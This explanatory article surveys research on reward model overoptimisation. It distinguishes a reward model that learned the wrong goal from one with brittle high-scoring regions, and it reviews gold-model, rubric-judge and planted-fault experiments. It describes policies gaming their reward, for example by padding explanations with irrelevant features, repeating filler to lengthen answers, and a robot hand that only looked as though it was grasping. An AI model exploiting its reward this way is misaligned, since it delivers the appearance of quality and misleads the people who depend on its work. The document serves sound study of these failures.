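# Experiments that test whether a reward model misunderstood its goal or has a brittle score surface

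## Two explanations for a reward model that fails

A reward model is a neural network that scores the outputs of another AI system. Developers train it on comparisons between outputs to predict which output people would prefer, then use its scores to improve the system. Most of this work concerns language models, but developers also use the method for robots and game-playing programs. A well-known weakness is that when developers optimize a system heavily for high scores, the score keeps rising while the real quality of the outputs levels off and can eventually fall.

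There are two common explanations for why a reward model fails. It may have learned the wrong goal, for example by scoring answers that sound confident above answers that are right. Or it may have learned roughly the right goal but give far too high a score to a few unusual outputs, which a search for high scores will eventually find. The two faults seem to need different repairs. Better labels should help if the model learned the wrong goal, but they seem less likely to correct the score of an unusual output that no labeller saw.

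### How a reward model learns its scores

The training data consist of prompts, each with two outputs and a label for the one that a person preferred. To turn such labels into scores, developers usually borrow a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In the account in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, each item has a hidden strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of the two strengths added together. Writing each strength as e raised to a score r gives

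P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each output a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points 95%.

Training then adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

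loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

If the network scores the preferred output three points above the other, the loss is about 0.05 and the scores barely change. If it scores the preferred output three points lower instead, the loss is about 3.05 and the scores change substantially.

This formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 7 means nothing on its own. The loss also directly constrains only the scores of outputs that appear in the labelled pairs. The range of these outputs is the coverage of the data. The network still scores outputs outside that range, but those scores are extrapolations that no label has corrected.

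### How a system is optimised against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which draws n outputs from a fixed model for the same prompt, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) treats this as a mild form of optimisation that needs no training.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an update changes the policy so that higher-scoring kinds of output become more likely. Over many rounds, the policy can drift to outputs that the original model would almost never have produced.

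Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved. It is the average, over the optimised model's outputs, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become than it was under the original model. It is zero if nothing has changed. If the optimised model produces only outputs from what used to be the top 1%, in their old proportions, the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-n it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the average score to keep the policy near its starting point. As Eisenstein and colleagues note, this limits how far the policy can move towards errors in the reward model but does not correct them.

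The proxy reward is the score being optimised. The gold reward is whatever an experiment treats as the truth, and an exploit is an output with a high proxy reward and a low gold reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tracked both rewards and found that the gold reward rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Overoptimisation means optimising past the point where the gold reward stops rising with the proxy reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start from the same problem, that performance can plateau or degrade beyond a certain KL budget.

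### Semantic and structural failure

Suppose a language model answers factual questions, and two teams each train a reward model to pick the accurate answers.

The first team's reward model, called the tone model here, scores how confident an answer sounds. Even among ordinary answers, a confident wrong one scores higher than a hesitant right one. This is a semantic failure, which means the reward model ranks ordinary outputs by the wrong property.

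The other team's network, here called the string model, ranks ordinary answers by accuracy, as intended, but gives a huge score to any answer that contains a certain odd string of characters. This is a structural failure, in which a reward model ranks ordinary outputs by roughly the right property but gives wrong scores to some outputs that search can find.

An invented calculation shows what best-of-n does with each model. For the tone model, suppose confidence follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Accuracy rises with confidence at first, because people who know an answer tend to state it plainly, but the most confident answers omit every caveat and include some made-up details. Let the average gold reward at confidence t be 2t − (t² − 1)/2, which peaks at t = 2. For the string model, suppose the gold reward of ordinary answers follows the same normal distribution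 and the proxy reward equals it. One output in 10,000 contains the string, and it gets a proxy reward of 10 and a gold reward of −3.

| n | Tone model: proxy | Tone model: gold | String model: proxy | String model: gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.7 | 7.7 | −0.5 |

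In both cases the proxy score rises throughout, while the gold score rises and then falls. The string model's drop is steeper here only because of the numbers chosen. Several odd strings with a range of frequencies and scores could make it as gentle as desired. The plotted averages also don't show how the selected answers differ. At n = 10,000 the string model still selects an excellent answer on 37% of prompts and nonsense on the other 63%, whereas the tone model selects overconfident answers on nearly every prompt. In an example this simple, a person reading the outputs would notice the difference immediately.

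*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives a more general result behind the right-hand columns. It analyses a proxy that equals the goal plus a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve, optimisation does little harm. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, very large errors are common enough that the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores. So the gold score can fall even if the reward model has no systematic preference for the wrong thing.

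The structural explanation is older than reward models for language. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) is mainly about a hand-written reward, the score in a boat-racing game, where the agent circled a lagoon hitting the same three targets and never finished the race. Clark and Amodei also discussed rewards supplied by a neural network. Such networks have adversarial examples, which are inputs that the network gets badly wrong although nothing about them would mislead a person. Clark and Amodei warned that these could give a reward function "'unnatural' regions of high reward" that match no reasonable real-world goal. There is now little doubt that current reward models have such regions. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found gibberish that a top-ranked reward model scored above good answers, even though it gave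 random strings low scores. They searched for these regions deliberately, so their result doesn't show whether ordinary training runs end up in them.

### A rule that fits every label

Many real failures fall somewhere between the tone model and the string model. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained a reward model for a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. Nearly all the labelled examples showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. The reward model learned to reward a small *signed* difference between the positions of spoon and mouth instead of a small distance. The two are equivalent in front of the face, but a signed difference can go below zero, so the score kept improving as the spoon passed the mouth and moved behind the patient's head. This reward model predicted 97.6%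 of held-out preferences correctly, but a robot trained on it succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward.

Whether this is a semantic failure depends on which outputs count as ordinary. The rule is wrong and can be put into words, as with the tone model. But it ranks ordinary outputs almost perfectly and fails only where optimisation takes the robot, as with the string model. If the data included a few hundred labelled attempts from behind the head, the same rule would misrank ordinary examples and be a plain semantic failure. Without those attempts, no label in the data contradicts it.

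Agents can make the same mistake without a learned reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always to the right during training, so agents could learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin.

### How these terms relate to published ones

"Semantic" and "structural" are working terms here, not established ones, and other writers use both words differently. Zhang and colleagues call an exploit semantic when it is readable text, whatever caused it. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats reward numbers as syntax and the preferences they express as their meaning. Confusion is most likely with *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), which uses "structural failure modes"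 for cases where a misleading feature does predict the training labels. One such feature is the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around skin lesions they thought cancerous. A classifier that relies on the ink would count as a semantic failure here.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast those cases with underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. The telltale sign is that networks differing only in their random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training, go wrong in different ways. Underspecification is a property of the procedure and not of any one reward model, so it does not correspond exactly to either kind of failure, but it fits the string model much better than the tone model.

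Tien and colleagues use the term reward misidentification for a learned reward that has low test error but leads to poor behaviour, judged by the true reward, when a system optimises it. The definition covers both the feeding robot and the string model. It would cover the tone model only if the test data contained too few confident wrong answers to reveal its flaw.

The best-known scheme concerns Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four effects:

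- Regressional: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise, so the goal comes out lower than the proxy predicts.
- Extremal: selection leads into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: an intervention breaks the relationship itself, as when a teacher changes the grades and nobody has learned any more.
- Adversarial: another agent, with different goals, acts on the metric in a way that makes it fail.

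Gao and colleagues applied the scheme to reward models and showed that, at least under simple assumptions, the regressional effect alone cannot explain a falling curve. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are both normally distributed, then each extra point of proxy reward adds, on average, Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) points of gold reward. This gain is half a point when the variances are equal, and it can be small but never negative. The researchers therefore expected the extremal effect to account for most of the decline they measured, and thought their models in 2022 were too weak to produce the adversarial effect.

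Naming the Goodhart effect does not settle what the reward model learned, because "extremal" covers different kinds of failure. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two cases. In one, the learned relationship was only approximately right within the observed range, which describes the feeding robot. In the other, the relationship changes outright in some other region, which is closer to the string model. The tone model's gold reward *falls* only because the link between confidence and accuracy reverses at the extreme, so it is extremal too. It can look causal because knowledge makes an answer both firmer and more accurate, while selecting for firmness adds no knowledge.

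### What a controlled comparison needs

Researchers cannot use the curve to tell the explanations apart, so they have to change one component of the process, such as the labels, the random seed or the optimiser, hold everything else fixed, and compare the result with what each explanation predicted.

If the labellers favoured confident answers, a second network trained on the same labels from a different random seed should favour them too, and the failure should recur. The high score on the odd string did not come from the labels, so the second network will probably have its stray high scores on other strings.

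Holding the rest fixed is usually difficult. New labelled examples widen the coverage, but they also make the dataset larger, which might help for other reasons. *Rent-Seeking Language Models (2026)* controls for two such differences when it compares reward models built on Qwen and Llama, two families of language model. It trains the Qwen version on just enough pairs to match the Llama version's accuracy, so that both score 0.798 in the runs used for reinforcement learning. It also leaves out Qwen models with a different internal architecture, which would have confounded the comparison.

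Researchers have to write down before retraining which result would count against one of the explanations, because both are easy to adjust afterwards. If the failure recurs with a new seed, someone who favours the semantic explanation will say that the labels taught the wrong goal, but someone who favours the structural one can reply that both networks inherited the same weak spot from their shared pretrained model. A rule like the feeding robot's could also recur even with every label correct, because the data never showed a spoon behind anyone's head.

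## A large reward model in place of human judges

To see when optimisation has gone too far, researchers need a gold reward that they can measure repeatedly. Using human judgement would be too expensive, because quality changes only slightly from one stage of optimisation to the next, and detecting the change would take a great many ratings at every stage. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model as a stand-in for the human labellers, and several later experiments copy their design.

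### How the experiment works

The stand-in, or gold model, had 6 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in a network. OpenAI had already trained it on human comparisons for an earlier project. The experiment then has four steps:

1. A language model writes two responses to each of many prompts.
2. The gold model scores both responses, and the researchers mark the higher-scoring one as preferred. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 labelled pairs in this way and set 10% of them aside for testing.
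3. The researchers train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on the remaining pairs. Gao and colleagues did this with proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimise against the proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning. At each stage they also record the gold model's scores for the same outputs, but these scores have no influence on the optimisation.

The labels are deterministic, so the higher-scoring response always wins, however small its lead. If the gold model scores one response 0.2 points above another, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it only a 55% chance of winning, but the label records a plain win. A proxy trained on many such labels will be overconfident. Gao and colleagues corrected for this by recalibrating each proxy, multiplying its scores by a constant chosen to bring its predicted probabilities as close as possible to the gold model's on a validation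 set. They had also tried drawing the labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, but this gave noisier results.

The researchers also shifted each model's scores so that the initial policy's outputs averaged zero, which gives all the curves a common starting point. They could do this because only differences between scores matter. Neither this shift nor the earlier adjustment changes which output a proxy ranks highest, so neither affects best-of-n. The researchers thought that reinforcement learning was probably unaffected too.

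One example uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a proxy with 12 million parameters. Among 10 responses, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100 responses, the highest proxy score, 0.90, went to a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a gold score of −0.34. Scores for a single riddle fluctuate a lot, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

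### Larger proxies and more data

With the training data held at 90,000 pairs, larger proxies led to higher peaks in the gold score and smaller declines afterwards. The improvement was gradual, and Gao and colleagues described it with simple formulas. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost unchanged.

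More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Larger proxies needed nearly as many comparisons as small ones to pass this threshold, although Gao and colleagues warned that this last result contradicted some of their other, internal findings and might be a quirk of the set-up.

A small dataset also means fewer training steps, which could have explained the threshold. To check, the researchers trained some proxies for four epochs, or passes through the data, on the same 2,000 comparisons, and others for one epoch on 8,000 different comparisons, so both groups had the same number of steps. A proxy that guesses has a loss of log 2, or about 0.693.

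| Training data | Loss on held-out pairs | Gold score after optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, 1 epoch | 0.686 | Baseline |
| 2,000 comparisons, 4 epochs | 0.684 | No change |
| 8,000 comparisons, 1 epoch | 0.655 | Substantially higher |

The proxies had therefore needed more distinct comparisons, not more training steps. The extra data probably helped mainly by teaching them to rank ordinary responses at all, rather than by removing stray high scores from unusual outputs. Even the best loss in the table corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 52%, and the researchers chose these dataset sizes because they lie on either side of the point where proxies begin to learn.

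The results for size and data fit both explanations of failure. A proxy that is larger or trained on more data should rank ordinary outputs more accurately and also have fewer mistakenly high scores for a search to find.

### What consistent labels rule out

In this design, the same gold model labels the proxy's training pairs and scores the optimised outputs. It gives a pair the same label every time, and its labels reflect the same goal as the evaluation. So if the gold score falls, neither inconsistent labels nor a mismatch in goals can be the cause. The proxy must have failed to reproduce the gold model's scores on the outputs that optimisation reached.

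This rules out one cause of semantic failure, which is labellers rewarding the wrong property and the proxy learning it from them. But a proxy can still learn a wrong rule from correct labels, as the feeding robot's reward model did. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy that keeps scoring longer answers higher because longer answers were always better in the training data. A small proxy may also be unable to represent the gold model's rule, and so use a cruder one even for ordinary responses. A falling gold curve therefore can't be blamed on wrong labels, but it doesn't show whether the proxy misunderstood the goal or has a brittle score surface.

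### Adding human inconsistency back

Real labellers disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves, so perfectly consistent labels might make the experiment unrealistic. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulates human feedback with this variation. It uses 13 simulated annotators, created by giving several commercial language models different instructions and examples. For training, it also flips 25% of the labels at random. Without the flips, the annotators agreed with the majority of three human labellers 65% of the time, about as often as another human did (66%).

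Dubois and colleagues then compared labels from human crowdworkers, the noisy simulated annotators, and a single GPT-4 prompt that gives nearly the same answer each time. For each source, they trained a proxy, optimised against it, and measured how often judges of the same type preferred the results to those of a fixed reference model. This win rate rose and then fell with the human labels and the noisy simulated ones, but it did not fall with the single GPT-4 prompt. When they removed parts of the simulator, overoptimisation was strongest when the simulator had both the 13 annotators and the random flips, and it seemed to occur with the flips alone.

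This differs from the earlier result, in which perfectly consistent labels still led to overoptimisation. The most likely reason is that Dubois and colleagues used larger proxies and optimised against them less. Their proxies had 7 billion parameters, more than any of Gao and colleagues' proxies, and they used best-of-n with n = 1,024, whereas Gao and colleagues went as far as 60,000. Noise probably makes the decline start earlier, but a decline can happen without it.

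Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, provide some support for this. They mainly tested whether combining several proxies helps, but they first repeated the gold-model design with openly available models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and their proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion. They made one set of labels without noise and another in which they mislabelled 25% of the pairs, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. The effects of proxy size and data size followed the same trends as before. For best-of-n, they showed this with the noisy labels, because overoptimisation was hard to observe without noise at the values of n they had the compute to test, which went up to 12,500.

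Random flips help tell the two explanations apart because they do not favour any particular property. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, the response with the higher gold score is still labelled the better one three times out of four, and with enough data a proxy could recover the original ranking. So when flips alone make overoptimisation worse, they do so by making the proxy a less accurate estimate of the same goal, which is closer to structural failure than to semantic failure. Human errors are not all random, though. Dubois and colleagues found that both their crowdworkers and their simulated annotators preferred longer responses, and a bias like that points the proxy towards a different goal.

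Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on the same noise-free labels with different random seeds. The proxy with the highest loss on held-out pairs did not overoptimise, while others with lower losses did. Gao and colleagues had suggested that proxies with equal held-out loss would be equally robust, and had found weak evidence for this across a wide range of sizes. But held-out loss seems to be a poor guide to robustness, at least when the differences in loss are small.

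The other observation is that a policy trained against a single proxy, when asked for the airport closest to Seattle, named the right one and then repeated, sentence after sentence, that it was a major hub. Coste and colleagues concluded that long answers earned a high proxy score whatever they contained. A person can put this rule into words, like the tone model's, but it may have worked well enough on the ordinary, shorter answers in the training data, which would make it closer to the feeding robot's rule.

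### Rubrics and a stronger judge

Some developers now use rubrics in place of a reward model trained on comparisons. A rubric is a list of written criteria for a prompt, such as "mentions when to see a doctor". A language model judges which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share met. This kind of reward might be harder to exploit because the criteria are explicit.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two judges. The proxy judge, GPT-4o mini, supplied the reward during training. The gold judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from a different developer that costs about 20 times as much to run. Every 20 training steps, both judges graded the policy's responses on a benchmark outside the training data.

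When a policy with 8 billion parameters was trained on medical questions, its gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and had fallen by step 600. Its proxy score kept rising and reached 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Late in training, the responses were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every response to a science question ran to the maximum length.

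Unlike in the original design, the gold judge in this experiment did not supply any training labels, so the two judges could disagree from the start. Their initial gap on the medical benchmark was 29 points. Yang and colleagues therefore rely on how the curves diverge, not on the size of the gap. If the gold judge were simply too strict by a constant amount, its whole curve would be lower, but it would not turn downwards while the proxy's curve kept rising. They acknowledge that this argument fails if the gold judge's errors change as the outputs change. They also checked which criteria the proxy judge had wrongly credited and read the later outputs. Both checks pointed to formulaic responses rather than an error by the gold judge.

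They also tried the remedy that gives the paper its name, leaving a random part of each rubric out of the reward at each training step so that no single criterion counted every time. Leaving out about half of the criteria raised the average gold score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. It did not prevent the decline, which is unsurprising because the proxy judge still makes the same mistakes. On science, the gold score fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the remedy. The policy seems to exploit those mistakes more slowly, although nearly all of these comparisons rest on one training run per condition.

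### When the gold score is wrong

A learned gold reward is only a model of human preference, which Gao and colleagues regard as the main limitation of their work. Human labellers sometimes choose an output that only *appears* to do what they want. For example, a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as though it was grasping a ball. A gold model trained on such labels learns the same mistake, and the experiment then treats its high scores for that mistake as a sign of quality. If the gold model gave high scores to confident errors, the experiment would not reveal this fault in a proxy that did the same.

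The gold model can score a wrong answer above the right one, as it did on the riddle about holes and water. The proxy's top choice among 30,000 responses was a sentence about potholes letting in water and damaging vehicles. The gold model gave it 0.55, higher than its score for "A sponge", though anyone reading the two answers would choose the sponge. One riddle does not invalidate an average over many prompts.

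The gold model and the proxy may also make the same mistakes. Researchers usually adapt pretrained language models into reward models, and they often use the same family for the gold model and the proxy. Gao and colleagues built all their models on GPT-3, and they warned that correlation between reward models might keep their results from applying to human judges. If both models overrate the same kind of output, optimisation raises both scores, which looks like real progress and makes overoptimisation seem milder than it is.

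Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, ran into this problem with creative writing. They trained a gold model with 32 billion parameters on pairs of stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the preferred one. It agreed with 79% of the vote-based labels on held-out pairs. They then used its labels to train smaller proxies that read two stories and write which is better. Some proxies gave a verdict immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first.

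The reasoning proxies agreed with the gold model more often than the proxies without reasoning did on stories by human writers. But when Raychev and colleagues trained policies against both types, the proxies without reasoning led to higher peak gold scores in seven of eight comparisons. They may have been safer to optimise against, or they may have resembled the gold model, which also gave its verdicts without reasoning. All the models came from the Qwen3 family. Raychev and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that judges without reasoning may fall back on the preferences of the models they came from when the text is unfamiliar. The gold model and the proxies without reasoning could then agree for reasons that have nothing to do with good writing.

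The gold model may be unreliable on strange outputs, because it was trained on limited data and optimisation produces text unlike anything in those data. Raychev and colleagues say that 79% agreement on human stories does not establish that the gold model is reliable on stories written by an optimised policy. In one of their settings, 94% of the outputs from the highest-scoring stage of training began with the same line. The gold model compares two stories for one prompt at a time, so it cannot penalise a line that recurs across prompts. It can also underrate text that people would like, in which case the experiment shows a decline that did not happen.

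### Checking with another judge

Researchers can check for shared blind spots and errors on strange outputs by rescoring the same outputs with a second gold model, or with judges that had no part in the experiment. This check has four possible results for an output with a high proxy score.

| Gold model | Second judge | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The output is an exploit of the proxy. |
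| High | Low | The gold model and the proxy share a blind spot, or the second judge is wrong. |
| Low | High | The gold model is wrong, or the exploit also fools the second judge. |
| High | High | The output is good, or all three models share a blind spot. |

The check is more informative when the second judge comes from a different model family from the gold model. Raychev and colleagues used a larger Qwen3 model to compare stories from policies trained against the two types of proxy. It preferred the stories favoured by the main result in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%). With so few comparisons, the true figure could plausibly be from 42% to 63%, so the check neither confirms nor overturns the gold model's result. Because the second judge was also a Qwen3 model, it might have the same blind spots as the gold model.

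*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports a check with judges from two model families in a different setting, where the researchers improved an agent's instructions instead of training a policy. When the judges disagreed, the one from the original family was more lenient. The agent still improved under the other judge, and on 12 held-out tasks the gain was larger than under the original judge (0.129, compared with 0.069), so the original judge's leniency had not created the gain.

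Before the main experiment, researchers often check that their judges agree on ordinary outputs. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, for example, two gold models from different families have a correlation of 0.925 on reference outputs, and judges from unrelated families agree with the gold reward on about 85–87% of pairs. Such high agreement makes it unlikely that the gold reward measures something idiosyncratic in ordinary text. It is much weaker evidence about exploits, because ordinary samples rarely contain them.

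The string model, for example, produces its odd string in one output in 10,000. A validation set of 1,000 pairs, the size that Raychev and colleagues used, has 2,000 outputs, so there is an 82% chance that none of them contains the string. In that case, two judges could agree on every pair while scoring the string in opposite ways. Yet best-of-n with n = 10,000 selected outputs with the string on most prompts.

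There is also some direct evidence that model judges can agree with people on ordinary outputs but disagree with them after optimisation. The simulated annotators in *AlpacaFarm* matched the human majority about as well as another human did. When Dubois and colleagues trained a policy on the noisy simulated labels, its win rate with the simulated judges rose from 37% to 47%. With human judges, the best policy trained this way had a win rate of 43%, compared with 44% for the model it had started from. Dubois and colleagues attributed the poor result to the noise they had added to the training labels, and a policy trained on the consistent GPT-4 labels did reach 50% with human judges. But the noise doesn't explain why the win rate rose ten points with the simulated judges, which graded without it, and didn't rise with human judges.

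## Exact gold rewards and deliberately planted faults

A learned gold model can incorrectly score the outputs that optimisation produces. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a task in which a program computes the true reward exactly. They use that program as the gold reward and a copy with one deliberately added fault as the proxy reward.

An experiment like this is a positive control, like checking a test for lead on a sample with lead added. Researchers plant a known fault and record the pattern it leaves in the scores and outputs, so that they can look for that pattern when the cause is unknown. They also train against the intact program to see what happens without a fault.

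The proxy's own training records cannot replace the gold reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for verifiers, which are programs or models that accept or reject outputs. Suppose a verifier accepts 100 answers, and either all of them are right or 30 are wrong. Training uses only the verdicts, so it leaves the same records in both cases. An alarm based on those records would therefore go off equally often in both. The proof doesn't cover a person who reads the answers and notices mistakes, because that person adds information about correctness that the verdicts lack.

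### Access rules with a known right answer

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built an experiment around access rules, which decide whether to allow or block a request, such as an AI agent's attempt to send an email. Each request has ten features, including the user's role, how they logged in and where the data would go. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to work out the decision for every one.

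A language model receives a request, the rules and the decision, and writes a short explanation. The gold reward measures whether the explanation cites the features that really settled the matter. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the same decision, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if dropping any feature would break that guarantee. The program finds every minimal sufficient set and then calculates:

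- precision P, the share of the cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient set;
- recall R, the largest share of any single minimal sufficient set that the explanation cites;
- the gold reward, 2PR / (P + R), minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision.

For example, suppose three features form the only minimal sufficient set. An explanation that cites just those three gets a gold reward of 1. If it adds five irrelevant features, recall stays at 1, but precision falls to 3/8 and the gold reward falls to 0.55.

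Arunkumar and colleagues damaged this reward in seven ways:

- **Outcome-only** rewards stating the right decision and ignores the reasons.
- **Sufficiency** rewards citing enough features to fix the decision, however many irrelevant ones come with them.
- **Recall-only** leaves precision out of the formula.
- **Extraction noise** randomly flips whether each feature counts as cited.
- **Coarse categories** treat related features as interchangeable.
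- **Outdated rules** compute the right reasons from a list with one rule missing.
- **Model judge** uses a language model, instead of a fixed program, to identify the cited features.

### Selection error and signed gap

Before training anything, the researchers measured each damaged reward on prepared explanations whose cited features they knew exactly. They used two measures.

Selection error is the chance that the proxy wrongly ranks a pair of explanations with different gold rewards, counting a tie in the proxy scores as half an error. An error of 0 means that the proxy ranks every such pair correctly, and 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

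The signed gap is the average of the proxy reward minus the gold reward. Arunkumar and colleagues call a proxy optimistic if the gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

The table below applies both measures to four invented explanations of a decision that depends on three features. All four state the right decision. The sufficiency scores of 0.70 and 0.60 are assumed, and the last proxy is the gold reward minus 0.20.

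| Features cited | Gold | Sufficiency | Outcome-only | Strict by 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three deciding features | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Two deciding features | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| All three, plus five irrelevant | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| One, plus three irrelevant | 0.29 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| **Selection error** | | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| **Signed gap** | | +0.17 | +0.34 | −0.20 |

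Four explanations make six pairs. The sufficiency proxy ties the first explanation with the padded third one, which counts as half an error, and ranks the third above the second, which counts as a full error. Its error rate is therefore 1.5 / 6 = 0.25. The proxy's scores differ from the gold rewards by 0, −0.10, +0.45 and +0.31, an average of +0.17.

The strict proxy's scores are all wrong, but they still produce the correct rankings. The wrong scores should do little harm here, because the training compares explanations of the same decision with each other.

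### What each fault did to training

The policy was a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. At each of 150 steps, it wrote eight explanations of one decision, and the update made those with above-average scores more likely. The researchers then tested it on 96 requests governed by rules it had not seen in training. Its gold reward was 0.731 before training. Training on the intact reward raised this to 0.838 with one random seed and 0.905 with another, an average of 0.871.

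Where the table gives two values, they come from two seeds. A step has no signal when all eight explanations get the same score.

| Planted fault | Selection error | Signed gap | Final gold reward | Steps with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 | 137 |
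| Noise, 5% of features | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 | 0 |
| Noise, 15% of features | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
| Noise, 30% of features | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 | 0 |
| Coarse categories | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Outdated rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 | 26 |

The sufficiency fault produced the clearest exploit. In the first run, the proxy reward on the test requests ended at 0.940 while the gold reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. The average number of features cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations also became shorter, so a check on length would have missed the padding. One explanation from the end of training cited eight features when only three mattered, and it received a proxy reward of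 1.00 and a gold reward of 0.55. Of the other faults, only the recall-only fault led to padding.

By the definitions used here, the sufficiency fault is a semantic failure because it misranks ordinary explanations and a person can say in one sentence what it rewards instead of the goal.

With the outcome-only fault, the proxy reward reached 1.000 almost immediately because every explanation stated the right decision. In 137 of the 150 steps, the eight scores were identical and gave the policy no learning signal. The gold reward ended at 0.714, within the margin of error of where it started. The policy had mostly just stopped learning, although a perfect proxy score beside a mediocre gold score could easily be mistaken for an exploit.

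Noise did about as much damage as the sufficiency fault. With ten features, flipping 15% of them changes the set of citations in about 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰). The final gold rewards under noise were 0.678 and 0.648, close enough to those under sufficiency that the final gold reward alone would not distinguish the two faults. The selection errors were also nearly equal. The proxy reward would distinguish the faults, because it ended below the gold reward under noise and far above it under sufficiency. The number of features cited would too, because there was no padding under noise.

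The remaining faults did little or no harm. With outdated rules, the proxy scores ended more than 0.3 below the gold scores, yet the policy did about as well as with the intact reward. In one set of rules, deleting a single rule changed 10% of the 124,416 decisions but gave a selection error of only 0.042. The model judge's scores were too high at the start of training, so Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected the policy to exploit it. But the judge ranked explanations fairly well, and the gold reward ended at 0.865.

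The researchers summarised these results with a formula in which damage is the average gold reward from intact training, 0.871, minus the final gold reward:

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a signal.

The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic faults and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, and the measured damage was 0.204. The formula is less accurate for the outcome-only fault, giving 0.071 when the measured damage was 0.158. The researchers chose the constants to fit these runs, so a close match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

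The larger constant doesn't mean that an optimistic fault does more damage over a whole run. The sufficiency fault did about as much damage as 15% noise, but only 55–66% of its steps produced an update, so it was more harmful per update.

### What replicated

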